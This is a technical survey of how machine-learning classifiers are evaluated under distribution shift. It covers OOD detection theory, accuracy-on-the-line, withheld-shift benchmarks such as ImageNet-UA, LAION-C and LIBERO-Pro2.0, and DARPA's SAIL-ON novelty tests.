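This comes to about 40% for the first pair of values and 3% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found forecasts that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of D determined which forecast the fitting procedure returned. Epidemiologists reduce the ambiguity with outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious. The sign company can likewise consult foreign sign catalogues, which helps with any change somebody has already recorded.

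A shift can also harm one model but barely affect a similar one. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with random first-layer weights and chose a small shift specifically to harm one trained copy. The shift roughly tripled that copy's error but barely affected another copy that had different random weights and the same error without the shift.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The company might accept that the classifier will fail on some signs and add a detector that recognises unfamiliar photographs and alerts the driver. Researchers call this OOD detection. Testing the detector raises the same problem of choosing which unfamiliar inputs to use.

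*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which out-distributions, the distributions that unfamiliar inputs come from, are relevant. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar photographs as unfamiliar. The other 95% form a new distribution, since part of the original is missing, but the detector flags none of them. Flagging 5% of photographs at random would work better. The same construction works against any detector that wrongly flags some familiar inputs. This out-distribution is unlikely to matter to a company in practice, but ruling it out already requires an assumption about which ones matter.

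One popular detector design uses a generative model to estimate each image's probability density and flags images with low density. Such models have given some unfamiliar images higher densities than images from the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' estimates. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that even perfect estimates would not be enough, because a density depends on how the developer records the data. For example, suppose two one-pixel images have brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.9 and densities of 2 and 1, so the brighter image looks more unusual. If the developer records the logarithm of brightness instead, the change of scale multiplies each density by the image's brightness, giving 0.2 and 0.9, and the darker image looks more unusual.

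Zhen Fang and colleagues used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study a more general question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Roughly, a problem is learnable in this theory if some algorithm, given enough data, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every distribution in an allowed family. They assumed that the test data may contain classes absent from the training data. They found a condition that any learnable case must satisfy and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

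If a familiar class and an unfamiliar one can produce the same photograph, the best answer depends on how often each does so, which can't be learned from training data without the unfamiliar class. Some impossibility results hold even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In that case, detection of unfamiliar inputs is learnable with fully connected networks if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition because each pixel has a finite number of possible values, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could collect enough photographs.

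These results are less discouraging than they look. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors. They again proved impossibility theorems but noted that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution, which turns several of the negative results into positive ones.

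None of this directly measures robustness. Under Fang's definition, only inputs from new classes are OOD, so a stop sign with strange lettering is not. A classifier may also label every sign in the second country correctly while its detector flags none of them as unfamiliar. The theorems limit the guarantees possible for detection across a broad family of distributions, but they don't show how well a given classifier will do under a given shift.

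Evaluators usually test a detector on a second dataset that stands in for everything unfamiliar. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual choices as relatively arbitrary. In one standard test, a detector trained on CIFAR-10 must separate that dataset's animals and vehicles from photographs of house numbers. The best detector ranked a random house-number photograph as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image more than 99.5% of the time. Mukhoti and colleagues trained generative networks to produce harder images. Some looked similar to the training images but belonged to no training class, and others looked different but did belong to one. Leading methods scored consistently worse on these images. However, models that did better on them also tended to do better on the conventional tests, so the choice of test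 changed the scores much more than the models' ranking.

### Evidence that real shifts are not arbitrary

That consistency suggests a good reply to the two-classifier argument. The argument allows any shift, but real changes have causes and limits. Road authorities want drivers to recognise their signs, and a new camera still obeys the laws of optics. If most real shifts affect all classifiers in much the same way, a tester can choose the best classifier without knowing which shift is coming.

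Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, provide the main evidence. They trained over 3,000 models, among them nearest-neighbour methods and random forests as well as neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted data, then plotted one against the other. For many shifts the points lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

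Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and its inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a is 0.7 and b is zero, models with ordinary accuracies of 90% and 95% fall to about 82% and 88% under the shift, so the better model stays ahead.

The fits were very close. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later dataset collected in a similar way. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years than their training images, with each model scored on the region of the world where it did worst. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

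The line is much more useful for ranking classifiers than for predicting their accuracy. Its slope and offset differ between shifts, so the sign company would still need labelled photographs from the second country to learn how far accuracy will fall there.

Miller and colleagues also gave a simplified mathematical model in which the line appears. Inputs from two classes follow normal distributions in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. The shift changes these to

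μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

where Δ is a random direction. For a linear classifier trained only on the old data, the two accuracies then satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

| Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whichever direction the classifier uses, so βΔ hardly matters. With d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.004 at 95% probability.

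The proof requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses Δ, the line can disappear. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the two-classifier argument. The disagreement is about whether real shifts are independent of the features that classifiers rely on. A change to a slightly blurrier camera may be close to independent, but a move to a second country that prints warnings on white is not independent for a classifier that relies on yellow.

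Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own finding that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts its accuracy under shift. When they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R² between the two accuracies was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images. On Camelyon17, where classifiers look for tumours in tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's slides.

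A high R² also doesn't contradict the experiment with 50 seeds. A line fitted to models of very different quality can explain most of the variation between them and still be almost useless for comparing models whose ordinary accuracies differ by a tenth of a point. Developers often have to choose between models that close in accuracy.

### When better ordinary accuracy means worse shifted accuracy

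On some datasets, models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data tend to do worse on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested ten networks on Camelyon17 that differed in their pretraining seed. They retrained only the last layer of each, from ten random starts and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, those with higher ordinary accuracy usually did worse on slides from a hospital not used in training.

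The ordinary accuracies covered a narrow range, so this pattern was hard to see. Teney and colleagues then trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. These models covered a much wider range and showed a clear trade-off. As ordinary accuracy rose, shifted accuracy first rose with it and then fell.

They also explain how the choice of models could have led earlier studies to miss this trade-off. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends merged into a vertical band, in which models had similar accuracy on ordinary data but widely varying accuracy on shifted data.

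Four of five further datasets showed inverse relations to varying degrees. One of the four, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about natural shifts than Camelyon17 because its makers pasted pictures of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Another was a collection of research papers whose topics drift over the years.

Relying on a shortcut differs from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Training favoured this shortcut because the marks carried information about the doctors' judgement, so using them improved ordinary accuracy. Training did not favour either classifier A or B. If the company selects by ordinary accuracy, it will choose between A and B at random, but it will tend to choose a classifier that relies on ink over one that doesn't.

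Later work has shown that neither relation is universal. Naganuma and colleagues, whose evaluation Teney and colleagues cite, tried a wider range of training settings and found patterns more varied than a line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer, can be enough to make the correlation negative. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift, given stated conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. These results help explain an inverse relation once somebody has data from both distributions, but the sign company cannot use them to determine which relation will hold in a country it has never photographed.

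### Benchmarks that never penalise the shortcut

A close fit to the line may also mean that the test was too easy. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo make this argument in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Koyejo's example is a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

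Suppose the tester evaluates this classifier on X-rays from another hospital, with a different scanner and different patients. If that hospital also X-rayed most of its patients after treatment, the tubes still appear in the images, and the classifier passes despite the shift. Salaudeen and Koyejo call such a benchmark misspecified, because a model that uses every correlation in the training data, including the false ones, still does well on it. The equivalent for road signs is a test in a second country that also prints its warnings on yellow.

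Researchers examined image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used suites for testing models on new domains. They found that many showed "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original domain also tended to have higher accuracy on the new one. They argue that these datasets are misspecified, because a benchmark that exposes a shortcut should break this correlation. They recommend choosing benchmarks without it and not averaging scores over several datasets, since an average can hide the result from one revealing dataset.

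This changes how to interpret Miller's result. The straight line is reassuring if it appeared across so many shifts because real shifts are mostly mild, but not if researchers happened to collect data in which the shortcuts still worked. Both explanations could be true of different datasets. A benchmark that falls on the line may suit a company whose deployment will preserve the same correlations, but the company would need to know that beforehand. A benchmark that departs from the line isn't necessarily representative either, since it may penalise models for using a shortcut that never fails in deployment and miss one that does.

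### Shifts in variables the model cannot observe

Sometimes a tester has many inputs from the new setting but not the correct answers. A common approach is to reweight the old, labelled examples to resemble the new inputs, then estimate the new error from them. Reweighting can correct only for differences that appear in the model's data.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways in which a relevant difference can go unrecorded. The difference may lie outside the text, for example in who wrote or labelled it. Or it may be in the text, where a human reader could find it, but be lost when the model turns the text into numbers. The model may then be unable to distinguish two sets of messages that need different answers.

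Lin and colleagues limit how far such omitted variables can push the estimate from the truth:

| estimated loss − true loss | ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The tester can calculate σ and ν from the available data. σ measures how badly the recorded features predict the model's loss, and ν grows as the recorded features of the old and new texts diverge. The data do not determine the other three terms, which describe the omitted variables: how much these variables would help predict the loss (C_Y), how much they would help distinguish old texts from new (C_D), and how far these two effects coincide (ρ).

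Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reweighted estimate is a 10% error rate, σ is 0.3 and ν is 1.2. The worst-case error rate is then 10% if the product of the three unknown terms is zero and 28% if the product is 0.5, but the tester has the same data in both cases.

The bound also assumes that everything that occurs in the new setting was possible in the old one. This assumption excludes the region R, where classifiers A and B disagreed. Omitted variables can therefore mislead a tester even when every new input could have appeared in training.

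Lin and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4.1, with competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset as the old distribution and altered versions as the new one. One set of alterations changed only surface details, such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the problem. The standard adjustment was too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the one with changed logic. Raising the assumed strength of the omitted variables made the worst-case estimate match the true performance. The researchers could tell which strength produced this match because they had the correct answers, but a tester without them has to guess. One way to do so is to hide a feature that the model does record and measure how much the estimate changes. This gives a plausible scale for the omitted variables, though they may matter more than the hidden feature.

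## Using withheld shift types as substitutes for unknown ones

The road-sign company can't photograph a change that nobody has described, but it can test its classifier on changes that its engineers don't know about. Its testers choose three changes that they can describe, such as a foreign typeface, rust spots and stickers over part of the sign. They keep these changes, called withheld shifts, out of the training photographs and don't mention them to the engineers. Once the engineers have finished the classifier, the testers run it on photographs of all three and treat its accuracy as evidence of how it would handle changes that nobody has specified.

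The inference assumes that a classifier needs the same abilities to handle the withheld shifts as the unknown ones, even if the shifts look different. For example, a classifier can recognize both a rusty sign and one outlined in reflective studs if it relies on overall shape and ignores fine detail. However, all three of the company's shifts leave most of the sign's background visible, so a classifier that relies on its yellow color could pass every test and still miss white warning signs.

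A good withheld shift therefore has to differ from the training data and resemble the unknown shifts. Testers can check the difference by comparing the withheld shift with the training data, but they have no example of an unknown shift with which to check the resemblance. If they had drawn the withheld shifts at random from all those the classifier will ever encounter, they could use statistics to generalize to the unknown ones instead, but nobody has a complete list to draw from.

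### ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) applied this method to adversarial attacks. At the time, most developers tested a defence on the same kind of attack they had trained it on. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-UA, lets developers prepare for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and then tests their classifiers on six others. The ℓ1 attack limits the sum of all the changes to an image. Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters it in compressed form, Gabor covers it with striped noise, and Fog and Snow imitate weather. All six search for the most harmful version of the distortion, and light snow adjusted in this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

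Some attacks are stronger than others, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy of a defence that knew about the attack. Their score for a model M against an attack A is the Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR(A) = 100 × [ Σ Acc(A, ε_k, M) ] / [ Σ ATA(A, ε_k) ], summed over six distortion sizes ε₁ to ε₆

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at a given size. ATA is the best accuracy that ResNet-50, a standard network, reached at that size through adversarial training against A. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network the correct labels for the altered versions. In an invented example, a model's six accuracies under Fog add up to 280 percentage points and the six ATA values add up to 400, so its UAR against Fog is 70. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen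 adversaries* (2019) explains that a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence with prior knowledge of the attack. mUAR is the mean UAR over the six withheld attacks.

The attack sizes cover a wide range because results from a narrow range can be misleading. One model trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small sizes but failed at large ones.

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 models on 100 of ImageNet's classes against eight attacks, the six withheld ones plus ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The table shows the results for the models trained only on ℓ∞ attacks as the training budget grew.

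| ℓ∞ training budget (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | UAR against ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 8 to 32 increased UAR against ℓ∞ from 82.6 to 88.1 but cut mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. A tester who ran only the ℓ∞ attack would have preferred the model that did worse against the withheld attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy ℓ∞ training fits the model to ℓ∞ distortions and makes it less robust to others. The drop in ordinary accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the lower mUAR, because a model with a large ℓ2 training budget had even lower ordinary accuracy (68.3%) but an mUAR of 50.5.

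Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computing power of training on ℓ2 alone, but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. For every attack, some model trained against it or a similar one scored above 80, so not knowing the attack in advance greatly reduced robustness.

Evaluators also cannot calculate UAR for an attack that nobody has invented. To calculate its denominator, ATA, they must train networks against the attack, which requires a complete specification of it. UAR therefore measures how much a defence loses because its developers did not prepare for an attack that the evaluators already knew.

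### The 2023 revision

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023 and expanded the benchmark to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight core attacks form the test, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences. The new score, UA2, has no denominator. It is the mean accuracy under the core attacks, each at one fixed size:

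UA2 = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f)

This reduces the computation needed for the score, since nobody has to train a network against each attack first, but it also makes the score depend directly on how strong the evaluators chose to make each attack. The formula weights the eight attacks equally and excludes all others.

On the full ImageNet dataset, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a UA2 of 1.6%. Adversarial training raised this to 10.0% with ℓ∞ attacks and 13.9% with ℓ2 attacks. DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, had the highest score, 27.7%, without adversarial training. A network can evidently have some resistance to withheld attacks without resisting the best-known one, since a ConvNeXt-V2 network scored 19.2% even though an ordinary ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero.

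The results behind these averages vary widely between attacks. One ConvNeXt network with ℓ∞ training averaged 22.3%, but it got 47.9% against Wood, which overlays rings like those in timber, and 2.5% against Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. Its average would poorly predict its result against an unknown attack that worked like Kaleidoscope.

### Corruptions that differ from the training data

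Most changes to road signs are accidental, so the company may care more about random distortions than optimised ones. The usual benchmark for random distortions is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and artificial weather, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. Researchers often withhold these corruptions from training and use them only for testing. For instance, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed printed patches that make objects easier for a classifier to recognise. Neither the patches nor the classifier was trained on any corruptions beyond the standard variations that developers add to images. A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy on corrupted images by an average of 31.7 percentage points.

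Developers can also add their own distortions to the training images, a practice called augmentation. To keep the test fair, they leave out the exact corruptions in the benchmark. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is too weak. They trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with a different augmentation and none with motion blur, then tested them on motion-blurred images. Classifiers trained on colour changes did no better than one trained without augmentation, but those trained on geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, did much better. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image. Copies overlaid at slightly different positions look like motion blur, so the classifiers trained on geometric changes had trained on something very similar to the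 excluded corruption.

Mintun and colleagues measured this kind of similarity. They took a network that had trained without special augmentation and used its last hidden layer to turn each image into a list of numbers. The effect f(t) of a distortion t is the average difference between the numbers for distorted images and those for the originals. The distance from a set of augmentations to a corruption is then

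d = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖

where the average runs over random instances c of the corruption. The formula uses the closest augmentation because a network can learn from a few examples. In one experiment, the training images had a mixture of impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. An average distance would have missed this.

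They calculated d for 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between d and the error rate was above 0.6, so classifiers usually did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the network's features represent it poorly. Established augmentation methods followed the same general trend.

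Mintun and colleagues then chose new corruptions that were far from the old ones by this measure. Methods designed for corruption robustness did considerably worse on the new set, although some still beat ordinary training. This suggests that the methods' original gains were partly general and partly due to resemblance to the benchmark.

The sign company could use the same measure to check its withheld shifts. If its engineers train on coarsely pixelated photographs, a sign made of electronic dots may be less new to the model than the testers think. But d requires examples of the corruption, so it can show only that a withheld shift is unlike the training data. A corruption that is far from the training data isn't necessarily closer to what the second country has on its roads.

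### Leaving out one domain at a time

Instead of inventing shifts, testers can use existing differences between data sources. Suppose the company has photographs from five countries. It trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has left out each country once. Domain generalisation is the research field built around such tests. The goal is to use M training domains, each with its own distribution, to train a classifier with low average loss on an unseen domain.

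The five scores estimate how well the company's training method works for a new country, provided the new country differs from these five roughly as they differ from one another. The scores are not independent, because any two of the training sets share three countries. The company will probably train its final product on all five countries, so the classifier it sells will not be one of the five it tested.

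Results on a withheld domain depend heavily on which domains remain in training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) demonstrates this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut to the label. Colour is related to the label in the same direction in two domains, +90% and +80%, and in the opposite direction in a third, −90%. The standard methods did well on the first two domains and badly on the third. Adding a +70% domain didn't close the gap. Adding a −80% domain brought the worst result much closer to the median, because training now included an example of the reversed relation. The −90% domain was withheld in both cases, but it was a severe test only when training included no similar domain. If two of the company's five countries print warnings on white, the company would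 learn little about how the classifier would handle white warnings for the first time by withholding only one of them.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that the many special training methods proposed for new domains were hard to compare because studies used different datasets, networks and selection rules. They built DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine methods, and ran the methods under the same conditions. When they implemented it carefully, ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training data, matched the best methods across all seven datasets.

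They also argue that a method is incomplete until its developers say how they choose among the models it produces. Every method has settings, such as the length of training. If engineers choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the left-out country, information about that country has influenced the design even though the training data contain none of its photographs. A fair procedure has to choose the settings using only the other four countries.

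Pretraining can leak information too. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. Most developers start from a network trained on a large image collection, which may include pictures much like those in the left-out domain.

### Naturally collected shifts

WILDS applies the same idea to shifts that arose in practice. Its datasets include the tumour slides and satellite images that Miller and colleagues used, and it splits training and test data by characteristics such as hospital or year. These shifts probably resemble future ones more closely than synthetic distortions do, because a hospital outside the dataset will probably differ from those inside it in some of the ways that they differ from each other. But WILDS can include only shifts that people have already recorded, and a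 new type of scanner may cause problems that no earlier hospital had.

A natural shift can also be a weak test. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined datasets that researchers commonly use to test language models on unfamiliar text. They trained T5-large to label Amazon reviews as positive, neutral or negative, then tested it on six other collections. They also measured how similar each collection was to the Amazon reviews by comparing the average numerical representations that another model gave to the texts.

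| Test set | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63% |
| DynaSent | Sentences that models find difficult | 57.30 | 47.38% |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 49.22 | 89.25% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.74 | 49.90% |

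The model did better on film reviews from IMDb than on the Amazon reviews it was trained for, partly because IMDb and DSC have no neutral reviews, which removes one source of mistakes. A tester who withheld only IMDb would have concluded that the model was robust to a change of subject, but testing it on tweets would have shown that it was not.

Yuan and colleagues responded with BOSS, a benchmark with one training dataset and three withheld datasets for each of five tasks. For each kind of source, they discarded candidates too similar to the training data, then preferred the one that caused the largest drop in accuracy. This keeps models from passing easily, but it also makes the benchmark difficult by construction, so its average score can't be used to estimate how much a typical unknown shift would reduce performance.

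Their figures also show that similarity can be a weak guide to how well a model will do. DynaSent is the second-closest dataset to the Amazon reviews by their measure, but the model did worst on it. The measure probably reflects subject and style more than what makes the sentences difficult. Mintun and colleagues predicted errors from similarity more successfully, but they compared simple image distortions.

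Natural collections usually change several things at once. Mintun and colleagues note that corrupted images from real sources mix changes in what the pictures show with changes in how they look. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) make a similar complaint about crowdsourced test sets for language systems in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*. Suppose the sign classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% in a withheld country that has a different typeface, a different camera and more snow. The company knows it has a problem, but not whether the problem will also occur in a country with the old typeface and no snow.

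Tan and colleagues recommend tests that vary one dimension at a time, such as spelling or grammar. The tester generates several variants of each input along that dimension. An average-case test scores the system on all the variants, while a worst-case test scores it only on the variant where it does worst. The dimension has to be narrow enough to vary, so "gender" is too broad but "gender pronouns" is suitable. Such tests show which change caused a failure, and they are cheaper than collecting new data for every combination. However, they cover only dimensions that someone has thought of, and they don't show what happens when two dimensions change together.

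### Robots and combined shifts

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It extends LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies had near-perfect scores. Some of these policies made nearly the same movements when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text or removed the object the robot was supposed to pick up.

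The new benchmark has 42 types of shift. In 22 of them, something differs from the start, such as the camera angle or the position of an object. The other 20 occur while the robot is working, as when an object moves or the camera image freezes. Across 17 policies, success rates without any shift ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Average success rates ranged from 33.9% to 71.2% under shifts present from the start and from 35.3% to 81.8% under shifts during the task.

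*LIBERO-Pro2.0* withholds tasks, not types of shift. It reserves 8 of LIBERO's 40 tasks for testing and publishes 39,390 demonstrations of the other 32 under the same types of shift as the test. If a developer trains on these demonstrations, the score will show whether that training carries over to new tasks, but it will not be evidence about unknown shifts.

The benchmark's training experiment illustrates the difference. The researchers fine-tuned the π0.5 policy on five families of shift, with ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested it on the same five families in the reserved tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from one family, obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The average gain on the other four was under 9 percentage points. To test for unknown shifts, the researchers would have had to train on four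 families and test on the fifth.

One comparison in the table of existing policies is closer to a withheld test. One version of the OpenVLA-OFT policy was trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark for the same tasks. When the new benchmark's shifts were present from the start of the task, this version averaged 59.2%, against 59.3% for a version trained only on the original LIBERO data. Training on one collection of shifts apparently gave no general protection against another. However, the comparison covers only one pair of policies, and both averages combine many types of shift.

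The researchers also combined shifts that most policies handled well separately. The table gives success rates for one pair, labelled S09 and S13 in the benchmark. Its fourth column gives a lower limit on the pair's success rate, assuming the pair causes only the failures that each shift causes separately. Under that assumption, the combined failure rate cannot exceed the sum of the two separate failure rates.

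| Policy | S09 alone | S13 alone | Lowest rate without new failures | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 63.8% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 86.7% | 12.9% |

The combined results are far below this limit, so the pair caused failures that neither shift causes alone. But the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. The test has eight tasks, and very different policies all scored close to one in eight, which could mean that they succeeded on one task and failed almost completely on the rest. The human reviewers checked the 1,648 task variants with a single shift.

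If such interactions are common, passing each withheld shift separately is weak evidence that a model will work in a deployment where several things change at once. Testing all combinations is rarely practical. The 42 types make 861 pairs and 11,480 sets of three, though some types could not occur together.

### Shifts already in the training data

A tester can withhold a shift only from training data that the tester or developer controls. ImageNet-C was a fair withheld test for Salman and colleagues because their classifier was trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on images gathered across the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar examples. A model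 may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has seen such corruptions before, and it is no longer clear how much of the progress on that benchmark reflects better robustness.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that these are less familiar than ImageNet-C's corruptions. The first, a search for similar web images, is informal. The second, that models do worse on LAION-C, is ambiguous because a distortion can also be hard when it destroys the information needed to recognise the object. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance. The third is the distance between the features of two image collections,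 which was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is better evidence because it does not depend on the models' accuracy.

LAION-C still separates models well. Among nine models pretrained on web data, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common benchmarks. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants.

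Li and colleagues' distortions are unfamiliar largely because they are artificial. A stop sign on a real road, for example, is unlikely to be a mosaic. Li and colleagues accept this artificiality in order to find something new. As training sets cover more ordinary conditions, testers must move further from those conditions to find a shift outside the training data, and it becomes harder to argue that the shift resembles what the system will meet. Even very strange distortions can resemble ones that other testers have already used. Li and colleagues acknowledge that two of their six resemble Glitch and Kaleidoscope, which were already among ImageNet-UA's attacks.

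### After publication

Withheld shifts also become less useful when developers learn what they are. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes this happening to VQA-CP, a test in which models answer questions about pictures. VQA-CP divides an existing dataset so that the usual answers to each kind of question differ between training and test. A model that relies on the usual training answers and ignores the picture should therefore do badly. But the division was public, and nearly all the published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed to do well on its test set. If "yes" is the usual answer to "Is there a…?" in training and "no" is the usual answer in the test, a developer who knows this can build in a preference for "no" and raise the score without making the model use the picture. The paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops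 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kang and colleagues anticipated the problem. They advised developers not to train on ImageNet-UA's six attacks, so that mUAR would stay valid, and encouraged training on other attacks instead. The 2023 version forbids training on its eight core attacks, but the code for all eight is public and the benchmark relies on developers to comply.

Following the rule against training on the core attacks doesn't fully protect the test. Suppose a hundred teams each try a new defence, and the community adopts the one with the highest UA2. That defence may be better in general, or it may happen to suit those eight attacks. If the next hundred teams start from it, the benchmark will have shaped their designs even though nobody trained on it. Benchmark makers can replace the shifts, as Mintun and colleagues and Li and colleagues did for ImageNet-C, but the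 replacements become public too. To keep a shift withheld for longer, a separate evaluator has to keep it secret.

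## Tests designed and kept secret by independent evaluators

From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a research programme that depended on this kind of secrecy. DARPA funded some teams to build AI agents and others to invent changes that the agents would meet without warning. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes the ability to act well in novel situations as a key requirement for potential military uses of AI.

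Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that the people who tested an agent had often designed it too. They couldn't be surprised by a change they had invented, and they may unintentionally have prepared the agent for it. DARPA therefore put a firewall between ten design teams and six evaluation teams. It also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder to succeed by building knowledge of one game into the agent. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and the shooting game VizDoom, as well as recognising images and people's activities.

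### Eight types of novelty

SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. *NovPhy* (2023) uses the same definition for a set of tests in a physics game. White warning signs would be a novelty for a classifier that relies on yellow to recognize them, even if its engineers never wrote that assumption down.

A working group sorted novelties into eight types. Objects, agents and actions concern single entities, while relations and interactions concern several at once. The last three types, environment, goals and events, cover more complex changes. Holder, Langley and colleagues use chess to illustrate the types. Swapping the starting positions of rooks and bishops changes the relations between pieces. If capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own, the interactions have changed. A change to the environment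 might push every piece forward one square every three turns.

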